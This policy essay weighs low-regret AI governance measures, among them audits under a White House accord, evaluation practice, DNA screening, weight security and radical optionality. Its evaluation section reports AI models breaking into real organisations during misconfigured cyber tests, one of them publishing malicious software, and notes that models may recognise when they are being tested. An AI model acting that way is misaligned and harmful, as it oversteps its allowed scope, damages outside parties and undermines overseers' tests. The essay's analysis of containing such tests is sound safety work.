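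Officials and the companies set the first deadlines on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would hire an external auditor, form an internal team, and announce how it would monitor its models for unexpected access to other systems. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

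By early December the accord had produced a schedule but no public evidence that outside audits had begun. Under that schedule, a committee that meets before the standards are due may have little to measure the company against. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. CAISSI could do some of this monitoring by repeating a sample of the auditors' tests, which would show whether the auditors were competent and whether the companies had given them a realistic version of the model.

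### Misleading tests and dangerous ones

Tests differ from real use, and some models may recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators also make ordinary mistakes. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agent may fail because the task is ambiguous or the test software is broken, even though it has the ability being tested. Apparent successes can also mislead. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that earlier methods for testing an agent that books flights checked only whether the final booking was correct. Evaluators could have missed a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

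What an occasional success means depends on whether evaluators are measuring reliability or danger. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* treats an agent that succeeds once and then fails intermittently as potentially unacceptable, which is sensible for a company that wants a dependable product. But an attacker may need only one success, so a model that is too unreliable to sell as a security tool can still be dangerous. If a model completes an attack in 5% of attempts, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

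Good evaluation is also useful if AI turns out to be benign, because it can prevent unnecessary restrictions. Suppose that holding back a harmless model for a month costs the economy $500 million (an invented figure). If IFP's fully equipped centre prevented one such delay every six years, it would roughly cover its cost of $84 million a year. It would also save money whenever a test revealed a fault that the developer could fix before release. On these assumptions, evaluation is close to a no-regret policy.

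The calculation leaves out the harm to outsiders that can come from testing how dangerous a model is. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 computer systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that month, also during a cybersecurity test.

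A government that tests AI models for dangerous abilities carelessly can leave society worse off than one that doesn't test at all. Public evaluators need to be especially careful because they sometimes receive models with the safeguards removed. An error in their laboratory could release an agent that the developer would never have sold, and a thief who copied the model would get its most dangerous version. If AI is otherwise benign, not testing would have avoided the losses from such breaches.

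Testing a model's ability to attack is low-regret only if the evaluators can contain the model. Cybersecurity tests need a network with no physical route to the internet, imitation targets that contain no real data, and a way for staff to stop every agent at once. Someone who didn't build the network should try to break out of it before the first test. These precautions could cost more than governments expect. IFP sets aside only 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, which may not be enough if each dangerous test needs its own isolated network. A new institute that can't yet afford an isolated network can begin with written questions and reviews of developers' own test records, and leave live attacks to a better-equipped partner.

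## Protective measures that pay off even if AI risk is low

Evaluations and incident reports help a government discover dangers from AI, but they don't stop anyone from exploiting a dangerous model. Protective measures limit the damage. Some also address existing problems, such as ordinary cybercrime, so they can be worth having even if AI turns out to be benign.

### The co-benefit test

In climate adaptation, a measure is safest to adopt when a present problem already justifies it. A city that floods every few winters can justify larger drains without forecasting the rainfall of 2080. James Baker proposed an early version of this co-benefit test in 1989, when he advised starting with steps that made sense on other grounds.

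If a measure costs C a year and prevents existing harm worth B, concern about AI only has to justify the difference, C − B. Suppose a programme to repair software costs $10 million a year. If it prevents $12 million of ordinary cybercrime, it is no-regret, provided it does no harm elsewhere. If it prevents $7 million, AI risk has to justify the remaining $3 million, which is much easier than justifying the full $10 million.

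Economists in the climate debate asked why people had not already saved energy if doing so paid for itself. Sometimes the savings had hidden costs. In other cases the person who paid was not the one who benefited, as when a landlord would have to buy insulation but the tenant paid the heating bill. Many protective measures against AI risk have the same problem, so it matters who pays for them as well as how much they cost.

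### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) borrows climate policy's distinction between mitigation (cutting emissions) and adaptation. Rules about which AI systems companies may build or release count as mitigation. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a given AI capability once people have it.

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation works on the last three. If a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick employees into revealing secrets, a company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise such emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that the criminal can't trust what he has stolen (remedy).

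They give three reasons for not relying on controls over AI itself. First, controls become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, users can remove or get around many safeguards. Third, controls block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that refuses questions about virology is less useful to medical researchers.

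The paper's nine recommendations include incident reporting, staged release of new models, and incentives, such as subsidies, for AI systems that defend against AI attacks. The paper is conceptual, and its examples are meant to help people think of measures, not to show that any of them works. Its historical cases are mixed evidence. British roads became safer for pedestrians, but societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

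### Finding and repairing software flaws

To repair a software flaw, someone has to find it, the developer has to write a fix (a patch), and every user has to install it. Criminals already exploit unpatched flaws to steal data and shut down hospitals, so most of the benefit of repairing them doesn't depend on future AI.

AI models have made the first two steps much faster. In 2025, entrants in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built automated systems that found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. The Firefox flaws that OpenAI's researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber are a more impressive result because nobody had planted them. OpenAI had an incentive to overstate this result because it was selling the model, but Mozilla's fixes suggest many of the flaws were real.

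Installing security patches is now the bottleneck. Suppose a company used to take 30 days to find and fix a flaw and now takes two, while hospitals still need 90 days to install the patch. The total falls from 120 days to 92, saving 28 days, whereas halving the installation time would have saved 45. Browsers update themselves, but the computers that control medical scanners or water pumps may run the same software for years.

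Defenders therefore need a head start. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving them the best models before comparable ones become widely available, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Cyber. This helps only if users install the resulting patches before attackers get similar models.

Software makers pay to write patches, and users pay to test and install them. Volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone relies on, and they would need help from governments or large users to check hundreds of reports from an AI model. Testing is worth the money. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites the case as an example of how one firm's mistake can spread through its customers.

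Little of this spending would be wasted if AI risk turns out to be low, apart from the money for replacing equipment that still works. Software defence helps least if severe harm comes from something other than a cyberattack, such as an engineered disease.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA online. To screen an order, a supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and decides whether to fill it. A pathogen designed by an AI model can't infect anyone until someone makes it, so screening can work even if the model had no safeguards. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening in the United States. They gave up little by signing, because DNA suppliers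 would bear most of the cost of screening.

On 5 November the White House issued a new screening policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

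- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software verified by NIST, the US standards agency;
- verify their customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

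The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers or machines already in use, and a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, quotes biosecurity experts who called the policy real progress but worried about orders below the length limit and about whether NIST would get enough money for its new work.

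Congress could close the largest gap by requiring gene synthesis suppliers to screen their orders and customers. According to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), a bill introduced in January would direct the commerce secretary to impose this requirement. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a fuller system. NTI wants Congress to merge the bill with one in the House and pass the result early in 2027.

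American rules reach only part of the market. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. But Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign companies may adopt the rules anyway to sell to American customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening by 2030. A malicious buyer who chose a supplier at random would still have up to a one-in-five chance of finding one that did not screen. If a refusal had no consequences, the buyer could try again. A duty to report suspicious orders makes each attempt risky for the buyer, which makes partial coverage much more valuable.

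Screening software also needs maintenance. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences evaded the software in computer tests. The study did not show that these designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before it was published, but researchers might not find the next gap before someone exploits it.

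Screening does less well than software repair on the co-benefit test. No publicly known attack has used synthetic DNA. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and cost over $200 million in decontamination, but they contained natural bacteria, so screening would not have stopped them. Suppose screening costs suppliers and the government $40 million a year, an invented figure. To pay for itself by preventing $200 million cleanups, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of one by 20 percentage points. For a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.004 percentage points would be enough.

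Screening is therefore low-regret. Most of the money spent on it would be wasted if AI proved benign and nobody misused synthetic DNA, but a skilled person could do so without AI's help. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. These pass the co-benefit test more easily because they also help in natural epidemics, which happen regardless of AI.

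### Securing model weights

A developer protects its model's weights by limiting who can reach them, encrypting them, and watching for unusual activity. It can also restrict how much data leaves the computers that store them. If the weights fill a terabyte and only one gigabyte a day can leave, a thief would need almost three years to copy them that way.

Protecting model weights from theft preserves options, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are stolen or published. It also addresses a present harm, the theft of trade secrets, which companies already have a reason to prevent. It is not adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because it controls who has the model.

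The company has too little reason to protect its model from theft, though, because outsiders would bear much of the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra security costs $30 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points. A theft would cost the company $500 million and other people $5 billion. The security would save the company an average of $10 million a year, so the company would not buy it, even though it would save society as a whole $110 million. If the model is harmless to outsiders, the security saves only the company's $10 million, a net loss of $20 million a year.

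Ordinary security is worth having even if AI risk is low, but protection against a foreign intelligence service is justified only if the model is dangerous. The most expensive security would also be wasted if other developers published equally capable models. If the cost of a given level of performance fell tenfold every two years, as in the GPT-3 example, a $100 million model could be reproduced for $1 million after four years. Securing a model's weights delays the spread of its capabilities, and governments would have to use that time to strengthen other defences.

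### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND has run 52 exercises based on nine scenarios in which very advanced AI causes a crisis, according to Girven, who works on the project. Each lasts two hours. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how someone playing the president's national security adviser leads the discussion. In its scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already.

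Across six runs of that scenario, players repeatedly wanted a credible way to verify such claims, established ways of working with AI companies, and the ability to act quickly. In another scenario, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players asked for rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan, all in place before the crisis began.

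The exercises are cheap. Players spent just over 1,400 hours in total, with about 13 people per run. Assuming their time is worth $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $210,000, plus the organisers' costs. Governments or employers would normally pay. If AI risk is low, the parts that apply to any emergency are still useful, such as learning whom to call and whether a hospital's backup power works, but time spent on the details of a robot uprising would probably be wasted.

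This evidence shows what players thought they lacked, but not whether rehearsal would improve their response. A government can learn more from a test that participants can fail, such as having a power company restore service without its usual software.

### RAND's proposals for resilience

Jackson argues that harmful AI incidents are likely to become routine. He relies on *Normal Accidents*, in which Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, whatever safety devices they have. A country's net benefit from AI would then be reduced by the harm these accidents caused. Jackson therefore treats resilience as a source of national advantage as well as safety.

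He illustrates this with a country that gets advanced AI first and a runner-up that starts later but suffers 5% less damage. The runner-up can eventually overtake the leader, but how soon depends heavily on how large the damage is. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the runner-up starts three years late. If the leader loses 95 a year to accidents, it keeps 5 while the runner-up keeps 9.75, and the runner-up overtakes it after about six years. If the leader loses only 30 a year, overtaking takes 143 years. When AI risk is low, then, resilience does little to help a country win a race, so it is worthwhile only if the damage it prevents outweighs its cost.

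Many of Jackson's recommendations could pay off even if AI risk is low. He recommends that people who let an AI agent manage their money keep an account it can't reach. He also wants companies to limit how many orders an agent can place in an hour, infrastructure operators to keep manual controls, and data centres to be able to stop one customer's AI without shutting down everyone else's. Manual controls also help when ordinary software fails, although staff have to keep practising with them. Jackson bases his case on hypothetical scenarios and the history of civil defence and counterterrorism more than on tests of these measures.

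Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, are more concerned with war. They fear that governments that expect the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage will take dangerous risks to get there first or to stop a rival. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster and keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

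The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers became less likely to strike first once each could survive an attack and respond. The lesson applies less well to AI, because a government can count missiles more easily than it can judge a rival's software. Protecting data centres also has ordinary benefits, such as fewer outages. New military countermeasures have fewer such benefits, and a rival might mistake them for preparations to attack.

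### Risk-taking, fast harms and advantages for large firms

Protection may encourage people to take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drove more dangerously, though later studies have mostly found that this cancels only part of the benefit. Some extra risk is intended with AI, since Bernardi and colleagues hope that adaptation will allow more open release of models. If a measure reduces the harm from each incident by 40%, total harm still falls unless incidents become at least two-thirds more common. But a developer that published a dangerous model because defences looked strong could not take it back if those defences failed. Governments should therefore wait for evidence that a defence works before relaxing the controls it is meant to replace.

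Some harms are too fast or too large for any defence. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some damage may be permanent. ChinaTalk makes a similar point about biosecurity, where a system that works 99.9% of the time can still fail catastrophically once. These limits are a good reason not to treat protection as a substitute for controls on the most dangerous models, but stopping most attacks is still valuable even if one gets through.

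Security rules can also favour large companies. If screening costs every DNA supplier $300,000 a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a supplier with sales of $1 billion and 10% for one with sales of $3 million. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, among the risks of screening policy. But without rules, careful suppliers must compete against companies that save money by not screening. A government could reduce both problems by requiring every supplier to screen and offering small ones free, verified software. It could also require AI developers to use the most expensive weight security only for models that reach a dangerous capability, so that a start-up would not have to defend a harmless model against foreign spies.

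## Whether small early steps are enough

Most of the measures in the last four sections cost little compared with the harm they could prevent, but people disagree about whether governments should adopt them. Some expect even mild new powers to grow into heavy regulation. Others fear that governments will settle for mild measures when only strong ones would help.

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made the fullest case for starting with such measures. Under their strategy, which they call "radical optionality", governments would avoid overregulating for now while quickly building the institutions, information channels and legal powers they need to respond to many possible futures.

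### The argument for radical optionality

The argument has four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such large military and civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
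- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The first assumption matters less than it seems, because a shorter version of the argument in Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only a small chance of transformative AI. The fourth matters more, because a government that could hire experts and write good rules in a month would have little reason to start early. The slow recruitment at the EU's AI Office supports this assumption.

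Libertarians are most likely to dispute the third. Winter and Bullock concede that governments probably overregulated nuclear power, but point out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. This shows that some technologies need rules from the start, but not that AI is more like a nuclear weapon than a nuclear power station.

The strategy is "radical" about public spending. In *Import AI 456*, Jack Clark of Anthropic, who agrees with the essay's recommendations, quotes the published version's call for governments to put "an extraordinary amount" of money, work and political capital into keeping their options open (Clark, 2026). A preview of the essay went further and argued that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, the other 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over.

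That claim can be checked against the $84 million a year that IFP estimates for a fully equipped American testing centre. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, and the centre has a 5% chance of making any difference. One year's spending breaks even if the centre, when it does make a difference, lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.0017 percentage points. For the expected benefit to be a thousand times the cost, that reduction would have to be 1.7 percentage points, which is a lot to expect from one institution. The spending is therefore easy to justify, but the preview exaggerated how far the benefit exceeds the cost.

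Political capital is scarcer than money. A government can borrow another $84 million, but a legislature that spends a year negotiating a transparency law may not have time to pass a second AI bill.

### Why it avoids restrictions

Winter and Bullock consider lost innovation a serious harm, so they are much more cautious about restricting developers. They think governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the legislature passing the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models a law covers, because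 an agency can update the definition faster than a legislature can.

Winter and Bullock also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely overall, because research would continue in authoritarian countries. Some advocates of precaution argue that even a small chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits could be just as large, since powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic.

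This reply is only partly convincing. A country that delays AI by five years loses five years of benefits but can still get the rest later, whereas extinction would end the benefits permanently. The two losses are comparable only if AI would have prevented some other catastrophe that happens during the delay.

### Four objections

An agency that can regulate may find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock answer that reporting duties, better hiring and model testing don't lend themselves to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Clark is less confident, because a determined government can turn an authority into something more forceful than its drafters imagined.

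Another difficulty, raised by a reader commenting on Bullock's article, is that White House supervision offers no protection if the White House itself wants to misuse an agency. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled, in Trump v. Slaughter, that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

But governments can also act drastically without much capacity. In 2026 the US administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's, while its own testing centre was barely involved. Keeping the centre small did not prevent the intervention, but made it more likely that officials would intervene without good information.

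**Flexible rules can bypass the public.** An agency can respond faster if it may skip the usual public comment period, but then citizens lose a chance to object. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance speed against public input, but they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something far less democratic, such as a secret national project to build advanced AI in a hurry.

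**Governments may abuse their control of AI.** Winter and Bullock take this objection most seriously. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The same powers could be essential in a real emergency, but because of the risk of abuse, Winter and Bullock don't recommend expanding emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

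Leaving out emergency powers makes abuse less likely, but it means that under radical optionality a government would learn about a danger sooner and might still have to pass a law before it could respond. As in the earlier monitoring example, a warning is worth little if nobody can act on it. If-then rules written into law, which Winter and Bullock mention as one form of flexible regulation, could fill much of this gap.

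**Private governance alone may not be enough.** Under some proposals, companies would choose among competing private regulators. Winter and Bullock support this in principle, but note that the main proposals all need a competent government office to license the regulators and remove bad ones. A group of companies may also write excellent standards, but it can't force companies outside the group to follow them.

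### Steps that suit several strategies

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), a RAND paper, reviews existing AI strategies and sets out six "archetypal" strategies that the United States might follow. It ends with several no-regret steps that could be the foundation of a full national strategy.

Starting from several strategies helps when people disagree about goals. A president who mainly wants the United States to lead in AI and one who mainly wants to prevent accidents would both need officials who understand the technology. If the first lost an election to the second, that expertise would still be useful. Participants in the Colorado River study reasoned similarly when they looked for measures that appeared in two competing portfolios.

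However, suiting several strategies may not be enough to make a step no-regret. The step would also have to be worth taking however the evidence turns out. Mazarr and Agachi start from the view that the United States is on the cusp of an AI revolution. If AI turns out to matter much less than they expect, a step could fit every strategy for that revolution and still waste money.

Chorev and Predd (2025) note in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that national leaders often have to respond to events they didn't choose, as George W. Bush did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that ideas that seem infeasible today may look urgent and obvious after a crisis. If so, officials should draft some strong measures in advance, including ones that no legislature would currently pass.

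### The case for doing less

Supporters of "permissionless innovation", such as the writer Adam Thierer, think people should be free to develop new technology without asking the government first. As Winter and Bullock describe his position, the government would enforce existing laws and help industry write voluntary standards. Nuclear power is the standard example of the harm regulation can do. Strict rules made it expensive, and air pollution from the fuels people burned instead may have killed hundreds of thousands of people.

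Winter and Bullock say that this view usually depends on doubts about how powerful AI will become, but some people who favour restraint don't have those doubts. Dean Ball, a former White House official, thinks that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years and regards AI-assisted bioweapons as a real threat. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because it should respond to what the people want. Ball does support some oversight, and has proposed a system in which government certifies private regulators.

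A reactive government has some advantages. It can write rules about harms it has seen, and it does not burden companies over dangers that never appear. AI companies can also be sued or criminally investigated under existing law after an incident, and the threat of damages gives them some reason to be careful.

Existing law did much less to warn people in 2026, as the Medicare breach showed. A government that responds to harm after it happens needs to learn about it promptly, so even someone who agrees with Ball has a reason to support incident reporting.

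A better argument for doing less is that rules are hard to repeal. Winter and Bullock themselves say that regulation is often harder to change than people expect. This applies to reporting duties as well as bans, unless legislators give each new duty an expiry date.

### The case for doing more

Supporters of stronger measures want licensing or a moratorium. Under licensing like the US Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, a developer would have to show that an AI system was safe before getting permission to build or release it.

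*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers working on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) may need more time than developers will give them. It argues that in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower all of humanity unless people significantly restrain AI development to provide that time.

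In such a scenario, better information would not be enough. A government could receive every incident report and test every model, and still fail to stop a company from building an uncontrollable system. In the earlier invented example, the information package left a loss of 40 in the severe state, and even that figure assumed somebody would act on the information.

People who want more than small early steps also fear that the chance to act will pass before the evidence is clear. If clear evidence comes only after companies have built dangerous systems, a government that waits for it will be too late to prevent them. Companies and armed forces may also come to depend on AI so heavily that no government could accept the harm of stopping it, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

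Strong measures can fail too. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by an expert who advised the US government on AI chip export controls, accepts that some chip controls are justified. But it argues that all of them have drawbacks and risks, which grow as the controls become more severe. For example, an international ban would need intrusive inspections, and whoever ran them would gain considerable power.

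Much of this disagreement is about probabilities. In the invented two-state example, licensing did better than the information package if the severe state was more than 59% likely. Someone confident that uncontrolled development will end in disaster is consistent in asking for licensing now. Bullock accepts this but argues that radical optionality would still improve on present policy from that person's point of view.

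Winter and Bullock add that a moratorium has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so its supporters should back modest measures while they campaign for stronger ones. This advice is sound only if the modest measures don't make the stronger ones less likely.

### Preparing to slow down

A middle position is to build tools now for slowing AI development and decide later whether to use them. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 called for such tools. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* develops a similar idea for the United States, focusing on the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

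The article favours a strategy of pacing this work but admits that its benefits may not outweigh its costs, particularly if the government regulates badly. It therefore sets five criteria for any preparatory measure. Among them, the measure should:

- target only development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
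- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.

The last of these is close to the co-benefit test for protective measures. The second separates adopting existing models from using models to design their successors, which people often combine when they argue about "slowing AI". For example, a hospital could adopt today's models faster while a developer waited for permission to let its models design the next generation.

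Preparation could fill the gap that radical optionality leaves. Suppose a government wants to be able to pause automated AI research for three months. It would need to know which data centres could do such work, have a legal power to order the pause, and be able to check that companies complied. If each took a year to arrange, officials who started only after a warning might have to wait three years to order a pause that they could have ordered within days had all three been ready.

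People who want less regulation will worry that officials will be tempted to use a legal power to halt research, and they have more reason to worry about this power than about reporting duties. Those who want more regulation can object that politicians may never use it, because a pause will always look expensive and the danger will always look uncertain. A narrow trigger agreed in advance would partly answer both objections, since officials could not order a pause whenever they liked and would have to explain themselves if the trigger occurred and they did nothing.

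### Federal pre-emption of state laws

US federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In June 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. A later version would have lasted five years, exempted some general laws and applied only to states that accepted certain federal money for broadband. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

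Supporters of pre-emption worry that companies will have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Winter and Bullock agree that a single federal system would be better in principle, but they opposed the 2025 proposal because it would have removed state laws without replacing them. Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), so it would have been unlikely to reverse the decision or write federal rules soon afterwards. Winter and Bullock would wait to see which state laws were harmful, then pre-empt those.

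This is a good application of option value, because Congress can pre-empt a state law later but may find it hard to restore the states' powers once it has removed them. But Congress's slowness also weakens Winter and Bullock's argument. If Congress rarely passes laws, it may fail to remove a bad state law, and companies across the country may have to follow the strictest large state's rules in the meantime. Winter and Bullock admit that their step-by-step approach would be hard to carry out.

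They therefore suggest combining the two decisions. Congress could pass federal transparency rules and pre-empt state ones in the same law. To keep more options open, it could make the pre-emption expire after a few years unless Congress voted to renew it. Companies would get a period of uniform rules, and states could act again if the federal system proved too weak.

*The flood*, an opinion essay, argues that the coalition against the 2025 proposal expects to get a better federal law later, as states pass more laws and the public pays more attention to AI. The coalition includes child safety groups and labour unions as well as people worried about catastrophe. It is good at blocking proposals, but its members agree much less about what they want. Waiting would then have little value for them, because they might not be able to accept a better offer when it came.

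The states still had their powers in August 2026, when Steptoe's selective tracker listed no enacted federal law on AI safety. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

### Whether modest measures lead to stronger ones

A modest measure can make a stronger one more likely by producing evidence, training officials and getting companies used to regulation, but it can also make it less likely by persuading the public that the government has dealt with the problem.

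In an invented example, strong rules would prevent 60 units of harm in the severe state if they arrived in time, and they have a 30% chance of arriving in time if the government does nothing now. The table shows the net benefit of adopting a modest measure first, depending on how the measure changes that chance and how much harm it prevents by itself.

| Chance of strong rules after the modest measure | It prevents 10 by itself | It prevents 2 by itself |
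|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16 | 8 |
| 30% | 10 | 2 |
| 20% | 4 | −4 |
| 10% | −2 | −10 |

A measure that prevents 10 by itself, such as a programme to repair software, is worth having unless it cuts the chance of strong rules below about 13%. A disclosure law that prevents only 2 does net harm if it cuts the chance to 26%. Information measures are therefore much more vulnerable to this problem than protective ones, because most of their value comes from how people act on the information.

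Some experiments have found that offering a small step can reduce support for a larger one. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments about a carbon tax and a "nudge" that enrolled households in green electricity unless they opted out. When participants could also choose the nudge, fewer supported the tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The experiments measured stated support, not the behaviour of legislatures, but one involved people who worked on policy.

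Research on actual climate policies is more encouraging. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that subsidies and other support for renewable energy had helped create industries that later supported limits on carbon. A disclosure law may not have this effect, since it creates few businesses that would profit from stricter rules. A law requiring outside audits would create at least one such industry, although auditors might campaign for more paperwork instead of more safety.

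Small first steps have led to large cuts in pollution under some treaties but not others. In 1985 governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer and share information, without promising to cut any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. The climate convention of 1992 also began with reporting and a general aim, but three decades later global emissions were much higher. Ozone was an easier problem because only a few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also required governments to reassess the limits at least every four years.

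American cigarette law shows how a modest measure can directly block stronger ones. In 1965 Congress required a health warning on every cigarette packet. The same law prohibited states from requiring any other health warning on packets, and for several years it stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements. Congress still banned cigarette advertising on television and radio later. But a second law prevented states from restricting advertising on health grounds, and Congress did not loosen that prohibition until 2009.

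A federal AI law that combined weak transparency rules with broad pre-emption could also displace stronger measures. States could still require audits or stronger safeguards if the law pre-empted only their transparency rules. If it pre-empted every state law on AI safety, it would block those requirements by design, whatever the public thought of it.

State AI laws have so far grown stronger more often than they have stalled. After California passed SB 53, New York adopted a similar law with more detailed duties, and Illinois required outside audits. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's advisers recommended that California collect more kinds of incident reports. The attacks that summer probably explain much of the latest pressure, so this sequence is weak evidence that the first law led to the later proposals. It does count against the idea that one modest law satisfies everyone.

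The voluntary White House accord is more likely to displace stronger measures. Politicians can point to it as proof that they have acted, although no court can enforce it. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a date to compare the companies' promises with their auditors' findings, and by preparing a bill to consider if the companies have fallen short. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers be able to act early and in ways they can scale up. For the accord, that would mean deciding, before the companies have a chance to break their promises, which ones should become legal duties.
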